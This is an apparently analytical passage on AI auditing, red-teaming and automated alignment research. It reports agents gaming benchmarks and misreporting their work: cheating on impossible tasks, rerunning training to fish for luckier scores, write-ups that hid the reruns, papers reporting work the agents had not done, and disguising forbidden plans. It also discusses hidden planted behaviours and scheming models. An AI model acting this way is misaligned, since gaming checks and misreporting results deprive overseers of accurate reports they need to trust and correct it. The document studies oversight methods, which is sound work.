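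*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The investigator, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded.

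These scores are a poor measure of false alarms. A successful run could include nine wrong guesses, and because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the investigator was never tested on a model without one. Some guesses counted as wrong may have been right, because the original model had quirks of its own that Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tests an agent that checks whether customers who pay to train a company's model further are trying to make it harmful. The agent caught 50% of the harmful training jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were harmful, it would catch 50 and raise 99 false alarms, so about one flag in three would be correct. If only ten were harmful, it would catch five and raise about 100 false alarms.

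### When a good tool doesn't help its user

Sheshadri and colleagues also gave their investigator various tools and found that those that produced useful evidence often did not help the agent using them.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A prompting technique, with a second model to write many varied prompts | 58.0% |
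| The same technique, without the second model | about 35% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| A tool intended to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Petri is an open-source auditing agent from Anthropic. The user writes a short instruction describing what to look for, an auditor model turns it into a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles, so a weakness in that model could affect both the conversations and the scores.

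With Petri's summaries, the investigator did much better on some behaviours and much worse on others. In 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, it identified models that defer to users even when the users are wrong. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. In runs where the investigator read the summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions, and in half of those runs it asked about ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself.

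The honesty tool did harm in another way, by often making models confess to faults they did not have. The investigator wasted time following these up. Other tools supplied good evidence that the investigator ignored or misread. For example, one model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

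The value of a tool also depended on how the target had been trained. Success averaged 51% across the tools on the easiest models and 22% on the hardest, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and been strongly trained not to confess it. On the hardest models, nine of the 12 tools lowered the investigator's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluator who tested a tool only on the easy models would think it much more useful than it is.

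These investigators were AIs, so the results are only indirect evidence about people, and a stronger model might use the same tools better. Still, the harm from Petri's summaries resembles what happens to people who see a verdict too early, in that the assistant's ideas replaced a search that would have gone better without them.

### Reading records of an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

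In the first study, participants supervised the agent as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall approach seemed reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised the approach.

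In the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's usual record and linked each item to the relevant evidence. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the usual one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
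| Time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is only two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from no longer rejecting right answers. Participants were more confident when they missed an error with the new display, possibly because it showed green ticks beside requirements the agent claimed to have met, including some it had not.

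A larger study shows that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

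Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

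A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. In other tasks, the agent's code openly failed the checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect could be much weaker than it looks.

Every participant in both studies had an agent, so neither study can show whether people would have done better without one. They do show that people often miss an agent's mistakes, even when they are responsible for catching them and have the means to do so.

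In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, Claude found that evidence contradicting the error had appeared in the record before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent had acted on it. Claude had to cite the exact step for each claim, so a person could check its findings without reading the whole record.

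In 37 of 88 runs, Claude placed the start of the problem earlier than human annotators placed the decisive mistake. This doesn't mean Claude was more accurate, because the annotators were looking for the step whose correction would have saved the run, which may come after the first error. All the runs were known failures, so the exercise can't show how often Claude would report problems in a successful run.

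### Red-teaming with and without AI

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to make an AI shopping assistant fail. Each student had 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI helpers. One suggested messages to send, one judged whether the shopping assistant had failed, and one drafted the report. About half of the students started with the helpers.

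| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Successful attacks | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Different strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Different types of failure targeted per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Students found far more failures with AI, and each student tried a wider range of strategies. The median number of students who tried each strategy rose from 10 to 21.5. But the group as a whole had already tried every strategy and targeted every type of failure without AI. AI is therefore likely to add more variety to one red-teamer's work than to a large and varied group's.

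The AI's suggestions also influenced the messages that students wrote themselves. These succeeded 12.9% of the time when the AI was available and 4.4% of the time when it wasn't, so students may have learned from the examples. However, six students said they were drawn towards the kinds of attack the AI had suggested.

Park and colleagues did not test AI working alone. The closest comparison is between the AI's suggested messages, which succeeded 19.1% of the time, and the students' own, which succeeded 12.9% of the time. That difference could be due to chance. Fully automated tools, such as the one from Mishra and colleagues, can also find failures. But no experiment here tested people, automated tools and the two together on the same target, so there is no good basis for ranking them.

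The AI judge performed worse than the AI that suggested attacks. It reported a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted turns, but only 51 turns counted as successful attacks. If both figures refer to the same kind of failure, no more than 19% of the judge's reports were right. Yet the students chose the same category of failure as the judge in 96% of the cases it flagged. They also rated 43% of assisted turns and 14% of unassisted ones as high or critical severity. The AI assistance as a whole seems to have produced many more real failures, but also many more false alarms.

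### Findings that can be reproduced

A tester can check a repeatable attack by sending the message again and seeing whether the model misbehaves. It doesn't matter how the assistant arrived at a good suggestion, and a bad one wastes only the time it takes to test, so an assistant can help with this work even if it is fairly unreliable.

The cost of testing can be turned into a rough threshold. Suppose an unaided tester finds a real failure every *T* minutes, and testing one of the assistant's suggestions takes *c* minutes. The suggestions save time if the share that work is greater than:

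*c* ÷ *T*

The unaided students found 11 failures in 852 minutes, or one every 77 minutes. If each suggestion took five minutes to test, an assistant would be worth using once more than about 6% of its suggestions worked. That threshold is far below the 65% or 70% from the alarm studies, and well below the 19% of the AI's suggestions that worked.

This low threshold works only if the tester runs the check and can recognise a failure. Repeating an attack shows that the model gives the same response again, but someone still has to decide whether the response is harmful. Students who accepted the AI judge's opinion were no longer checking that part for themselves. The tester also has to see the behaviour itself rather than rely on a model's confession, since the honesty tool in AuditBench produced false confessions.

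An assistant must also be more reliable if its suggestions displace better ideas. The investigator could ignore Petri's summaries, but they still did harm because the investigator put less effort into its own search. A red-teamer can reduce this risk by working alone for a while before looking at the suggestions.

### When an audit finds nothing

A single good finding is enough to show that a model has a hidden problem, however many false leads came before it. A claim that the model has no hidden problem can't be checked by repeating one message. How strongly an empty result supports that claim depends on the search's hit rate, which is how often it finds a problem when one exists.

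Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench, and that the investigator never reports one in a model that has none. With chat alone, the investigator finds 35.5% of such behaviours, so an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance from 10% to 6.7%. With the best tool, the chance would fall to 4.5%. If the model were like the hardest ones in the benchmark, where the hit rate is 22%, the chance would still be 8%.

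Repeating the audit helps less than it seems to. If each run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five runs would find a hidden behaviour 89% of the time. But the investigator tends to miss the same behaviours from run to run. With chat alone, it found one model's opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs. At that rate, five runs would find it 28% of the time. With a different tool, the investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs, so changing the method can help much more than repeating it.

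In the red-teaming experiment, 35 of the 71 students found no failures either with or without AI. Each could have reported that the shopping assistant had passed, although other students attacked it successfully 62 times.

Hit rates measured on planted behaviours may also be wrong for natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because the training that creates them changes only a small part of the model. A model that recognises an audit may also behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a measure of how easily Petri's conversations can be distinguished from real use, which helps developers make the audits more realistic.

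An assistant can therefore be well above the crossover for finding failures and still do harm if people stop looking when it reports nothing. In safety work, missing a problem is usually a worse mistake than raising a false alarm, and replacing a human search with an automated one can lead to more missed problems. In the hidden-goal task, replacing a human team with a single run of the 2025 investigator would have lowered a developer's chance of success from roughly three in four to about one in eight.

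Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online shopping. The practitioners wanted to know what an audit covered, what it found and how it produced its findings. An auditor who has that information, and has measured how often the search finds similar planted problems, can say which problems the search would probably have found. Calling the model safe would also require evidence about the problems the search would probably have missed.

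## AI agents that do alignment research

A research project is harder to check than a flagged transcript, which an auditor can read, or an attack, which a red-teamer can repeat. There is often no answer key, because researchers have little reason to study a question they can already answer. The output is long and may include code, logs, charts and a paper. A mistake in preparing the data also affects every experiment that uses the data and every conclusion from those experiments. If a project has ten steps, each depending on the one before, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will get the whole project right only about 60% of the time.

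Without an answer key, a researcher can't easily compare accuracy with and without the agent. It is often more practical to count hours.

### A break-even sum

Suppose a task takes a researcher 10 hours by hand. Delegating it to an agent takes half an hour of the researcher's time, and checking the result takes two hours. If the check finds an error, the researcher discards the agent's work and does the task by hand. (These numbers, and the others in this example, are illustrative.)

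If the check catches every error, delegating the task takes 2.5 hours, plus another 10 hours whenever the agent fails. Doing the task by hand takes 10 hours, so delegating takes no longer on average if the agent is right at least 25% of the time.

Now suppose the check misses 30% of the agent's errors, and each missed error eventually wastes 100 hours, perhaps because colleagues build on a false result. An average failure then wastes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37 hours. Delegating saves 7.5 hours when the agent succeeds, so the agent can fail at most 7.5 ÷ 37, or about 20%, of the time and must be right about 80% of the time.

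In general, let H be the hours the task takes by hand, D the hours to delegate and check it, *s* the share of errors that slip through, and K the cost in hours of each one that does. Then:

required reliability = 1 − (H − D) ÷ ((1 − *s*) × H + *s* × K)

| Share of errors that slip through | Each costs 20 hours | Each costs 100 hours | Each costs 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% |
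| 10% | 32% | 61% | 93% |
| 30% | 42% | 80% | 98% |
| 60% | 53% | 88% | 99% |

An agent can be less reliable when the researcher also makes errors that go undetected. If 5% of the researcher's own results contain an undetected error that wastes 100 hours, doing the task by hand takes 15 hours on average, including the time lost to errors. If 30% of the agent's errors also go undetected, the agent has to be right only 69% of the time. That figure falls to 60% if 10% of the researcher's results contain such an error.

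Longer checks help most when undetected errors waste a lot of time. Suppose six hours of checking would let through only 5% of errors instead of 30%. If each undetected error wastes 100 hours, the required reliability falls only from 80% to 76%, because the check uses up most of the time that delegating saves. If each wastes 1,000 hours, the required reliability falls from 98% to 94%, which means the agent can fail more than twice as often.

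### Why errors might slip through

In alignment research, it is hard to estimate what share of errors go undetected and how much harm each one does. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that both could be high. They examine a plan in which agents gradually take over the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe.

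The plan's main product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, but argue that the assessment could still be convincing and badly wrong.

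The argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment implies about how a model will behave after deployment. Developers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal.

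Training can make the remaining errors harder to find. If people reward research that looks right to them, an agent learns to avoid the errors they notice, but not the ones they miss. Its errors may also be unlike a person's. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to a model that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. Agents can also produce far more research than people, which puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly.

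Even sound papers can lead to a false conclusion if readers wrongly treat them as independent evidence. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming but might all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer initially sees a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and the papers are then no evidence either way, the chance is about 5%, and even another hundred papers based on the same theory could not bring it below 5%.

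Most sciences correct their errors over time, as later experiments contradict earlier ones. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this, because a developer might discover an error only after deploying a dangerous model. Such an error has a very large value of K in the break-even sum.

Discounting each AI-written paper separately isn't enough to prevent false confidence. One reply is that people who know the research is unreliable will give it less weight, so lost productivity would be a bigger problem than false confidence, since a great deal of research would change few minds. But suppose readers in the example treated each result as only 1.1 times as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. Ten papers would lower the chance of scheming from 50% to 28%, which seems cautious, but a hundred, which agents can easily write, would lower it to less than 0.01%. Readers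 have to discount the assumption the papers share, which requires knowing what it is.

The claim that agents' errors are harder to find than people's also needs more evidence. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such tasks 29% of the time. Agents made serious errors in these tests, but evaluators caught them. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify. They offer no data on how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written research compared with human research.

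### When a benchmark decides

The argument is weaker where a score can replace a reviewer's opinion, as in Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model performs no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it performs as well as it would with correct labels.

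Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after about 800 hours of combined work that cost roughly $18,000. The researchers were adjusting known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones, so the 0.23 does not show the best that people could do. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts, so some of their final score may come from fitting that particular test.

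Tests on new material are therefore more informative. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect this was partly because they used a simple method to read the model's preferences.

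The agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem:

- They noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and they grouped coding solutions by the model that had probably written them.
- They trained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- They changed one prediction at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct answer.
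- They ran pieces of code to see whether they worked, although the strong model was supposed to learn this from its weak teacher.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones when the researchers tried to block them. Some of the tricks also worked on test questions from a different source, so an ordinary check for overfitting would have missed them. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries. Wen and colleagues add that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than coming up with the methods would have, which makes delegating worthwhile.

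A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), applied the approach to ten known failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on small models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. A separate program scored the results on several benchmarks and rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

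Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to perfect scores, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods the agents developed against a single one did not generalise.

Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, were also asked to propose methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The comparison is better evidence that agents can find useful methods cheaply (about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher) than that they are better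 at research.

This time, the researchers had prepared for cheating. Before training a model, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the result. AI monitors checked the code against the rules and the paper. A further review still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none was the method the researchers reported. They warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that did might be more successful.

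An agent whose work is scored automatically can fail most of the time and still be useful, because a computer discards the failures and one good method in 150 may be enough. People still have to make the hard judgement of whether the benchmarks measure the right thing, but only once for each set of benchmarks instead of once for each of 1,601 methods. If they get it wrong, the agents will efficiently optimise the wrong thing. Both studies concern problems that are easy to score, and the August paper says its results may not carry over to the hard-to-supervise research that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

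### When people have to judge

A score is also less useful if the agent decides which results to report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. In that paper's method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training.

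Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their records show that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also presented largely familiar methods as new. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the paper in training, got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, and it didn't mention doing so either.

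The write-ups alone would have misled a researcher. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check every result carefully, which reduces the value of delegating. In the break-even example, if checking took 7.5 hours instead of two, the agent would have to be right 80% of the time, even with a check that caught every error.

Open-ended questions are even harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. They allowed six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing for experiments. People who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

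The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers found a few minor results interesting. But the agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and inconclusive tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher.

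The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The reviewers listed serious problems together with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have reconsidered the research. A person might have made better use of the same reviews. But the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, so it is unclear whether it could tell good research from bad.

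The experts recognised these failures easily, but they had spent months on the same questions. A researcher who delegates a new question doesn't have that advantage. Kirgis and colleagues also say that a thorough review takes days, so the two-hour check in the break-even calculation would be optimistic for a whole project.

A larger test in other sciences found a similar gap between appearance and substance. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to suggest follow-ups to 15 of their papers and to specify what a successful one must contain. Nine AI agents each wrote all 15 follow-up papers. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had not done or numbers that its records contradicted.

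| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check, of 15 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 |
| Each of the other six | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and AI judges tend to favour models that resemble them, so its lead may be exaggerated. The standard was also strict, because a paper failed if it failed a single item. By that standard, the agents' reliability was zero, below even the 25% that the break-even calculation requires when every error is caught. A researcher who could use part of a failed paper, such as its code, might still save time.

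The newest models are better, most clearly on tasks where success is easy to verify. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

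### How much time agents save

Much of the evidence on how AI affects working time comes from programming, which is a large part of alignment research. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much.

METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools from August 2025. With AI, ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, probably the ones on which AI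 would have saved the most time. Some also worked on other things while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count.

Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of selective submissions. In the pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone used AI, so the experiment shows how much better the newer assistant was, but not how much time either saved compared with working without AI.

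These experiments also don't account for the harm from errors that nobody noticed. Some developers in METR's second trial said the quality of their work depended on whether they had used AI. If an assistant saves five hours on a task but adds a 5% chance of an undetected error that wastes 100 hours, it saves no time on average.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The most useful missing number is the share of errors that a competent reviewer fails to catch. Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring it by having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI assistance. The results would show which kinds of error reviewers tend to miss and which review methods catch them.

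In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers left 61% of silent defects unfixed, which gives a rough idea of what such a test might find. If researchers missed the same share of an agent's errors and each undetected error wasted 100 hours, the agent in the break-even example would have to be right about 85% of the time. Reviewers of research might do better because they would spend longer on each result, or worse because a flawed interpretation is harder to spot than faulty code.

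Planted errors, like planted behaviours in auditing, may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The test would also have to include sound papers and hide from reviewers which ones were sound. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected every paper would appear to have caught every error.

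## Measuring the crossover for a particular task

Planted errors can also help a team find the crossover for its own work. Published figures are a poor substitute because the crossovers calculated so far range from 0.38 to 0.80, and some kinds of help have no crossover. The team needs cases with known answers, people to judge those cases with and without the assistant, and a record of the assistant's advice on each case.

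### Setting up the experiment

Suppose a team uses the assistant from the earlier example, which catches 18 of the 20 bad transcripts in every 1,000 and wrongly flags 98 good ones. The team collects transcripts it already knows to be good or bad, either because an investigation established this or because the team planted the bad behaviour itself. It runs the assistant on all of them and saves the output. This takes no human time, and the team knows which transcripts the assistant judged correctly before anyone else sees them.

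A computer then randomly assigns auditors to work alone or with the saved advice, and both groups judge the same transcripts. If auditors normally skip unflagged transcripts, the experiment has to let them do so and count each skipped bad transcript as a miss. Otherwise, the experiment would leave out one of the main ways an assistant does harm.

The two groups should see the same screen apart from the advice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving the unaided group a placeholder with the same layout. Small differences can matter a great deal. In the cultural knowledge task from Shi and colleagues, raters marked four statements true or false. Unaided raters could type their answers in any format, and the software silently discarded 25.8% of them. Raters with Gemini's subtasks used a form that kept answers in the right format,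 and the software discarded only 0.08% of theirs. The lost answers accounted for most of the subtasks' apparent advantage on that task until the researchers fixed the software.

Some people in the aided group will ignore the assistant, but the team should still count them as aided, because ignoring advice is one way people respond to it. Unaided people who secretly use AI are a bigger problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety evaluations, warns that participants can use commercial AI tools after hours and that search engines increasingly have AI built in. The team can reduce this problem by logging participants' activity or supplying their computers.

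Medical researchers often have the same people work both with and without AI. Each reader examines every scan once in each condition, usually several weeks apart so that they forget the scans. This design is called a crossover trial because readers cross over from one condition to the other, which is unrelated to the crossover in reliability. It needs fewer people than a trial with separate groups, since each reader's skill affects both conditions equally.

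The order of the sessions can bias the result. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, readers worked without AI first and with it after a month's break, so anything they learned or remembered would make the AI seem more helpful than it was. *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* describes the reverse order, chosen so that leftover familiarity would be more likely to favour the unaided session. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used a better design in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. In each session, their nine radiologists used AI for one set of brain scans and not for the other, and the sets were swapped at least four weeks later.

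An auditor might remember a striking transcript for longer than a month. A safer design has each auditor read half the transcripts with the assistant and the other half without it, so that no one reads the same transcript twice. Even then, auditors may learn from the assistant what to look for and do better on their unaided half. Separate aided and unaided groups avoid this but require more people.

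### How many judgements it takes

L, the loss when the assistant is wrong, is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, because only the assistant's errors provide information about it. Let *p*₀ be unaided people's accuracy on those cases and *p*₁ aided people's. To estimate L to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, each group needs:

judgements = (1.96 ÷ 0.05)² × (*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁))

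If both accuracies are around 70%, this comes to 1,537 × 0.42, or about 645 judgements on cases the assistant gets wrong. If the team draws cases at random, it needs many more judgements in total.

| Assistant's reliability | Random cases per group for 645 errors | Effect of a 5-point error in L on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,225 | 1 point |
| 90% | 6,450 | 0.5 points |
| 95% | 12,900 | 0.25 points |
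| 98% | 32,250 | 0.1 points |

At ten minutes per transcript, 6,450 judgements would take each group 1,075 hours. Harm gets harder to measure as assistants improve because their errors become rarer. A team that tested a 98% reliable assistant on 1,000 random cases would see about 20 errors and know L only to within 28 points.

The last column shows that this matters little to a team interested only in average accuracy, because a large loss on very few cases barely changes the average. It does matter to a team worried about missing a single case of sabotage, because its experiment could find no measurable harm if it included almost none of the cases where harm occurs.

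The solution is to include more of the assistant's errors than a random sample would contain, then weight each kind of case in the analysis by how often it really occurs. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) used a similar method with X-ray images of bags containing planted weapons. Airport staff had missed about 12% of the images, but the researchers raised the share of misses to 25% in their sample and corrected for this afterwards. With those figures, each miss counts for about half as much as it would in a random sample.

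Xu and colleagues found plenty of errors by testing assistance only where their model was least confident. This method leaves out errors the model makes confidently, which may be the most persuasive. A team that has already run its assistant on cases with known answers can select from all of the assistant's errors.

Even 645 judgements may be too few, because the calculation treats them as independent. If each person judges 15 of these cases, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the team needs 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7 times as many judgements, or about 1,100. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends requiring p < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. An interval that meets this standard would require roughly twice the original 645 judgements.

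### From the results to a crossover

Suppose the team collects 2,900 judgements per group, which takes each group about 483 hours. The results below are invented. The second column shows how much of ordinary work each kind of case makes up.

| Type of case | Real share | Judgements per group | Unaided accuracy | Aided accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, flagged | 1.8% | 300 | 70% | 88% | +18 |
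| Bad, not flagged | 0.2% | 300 | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| Good, flagged | 9.8% | 300 | 90% | 78% | −12 |
| Good, not flagged | 88.2% | 2,000 | 95% | 98% | +3 |

Weighting each change by its real share gives G and L:

- G = (1.8 × 18 + 88.2 × 3) ÷ 90 = 3.3 points
- L = (0.2 × 20 + 9.8 × 12) ÷ 10 = 12.2 points

The crossover is then 12.2 ÷ (3.3 + 12.2), or about 79%. The assistant's reliability of 90% is above the crossover, so using the assistant raises accuracy by about 1.8 points. Without the weights, the estimated gain from the same data would be only 0.6 points, because the experiment overrepresents the assistant's errors.

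The uncertainty comes from the standard errors of G and L, which are about 0.57 and 2.9 points here if the judgements are independent. For any reliability *a*, the estimated change in accuracy has this standard error:

√(*a*² × 0.57² + (1 − *a*)² × 2.9²)

At 90% reliability, the change is 1.8 points, give or take 1.2, so the team can be fairly confident that the assistant helps. The crossover could be any reliability at which the 95% interval for the change includes zero, which here runs from 0.65 to 0.87. (If auditors each judged many transcripts, the team should find the interval by repeatedly resampling whole auditors.)

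The extra judgements on good, unflagged transcripts were worthwhile, even though the assistant's advice had little effect there, because G is small and depends almost entirely on these judgements. With only 300 of them, the interval for the crossover would have been about 0.60 to 0.97, too wide for the team to tell whether a 90% reliable assistant was helping.

The assistant raises the share of bad transcripts that people catch from 69% to 83% and lowers their false alarms from 5.5% to 4.0%. But on the bad transcripts that the assistant misses, people do 20 points (give or take 8) worse with it. These cases have almost no effect on L because they make up only 2% of the assistant's errors. The team still needs a separate figure for them because these misses may do the most harm.

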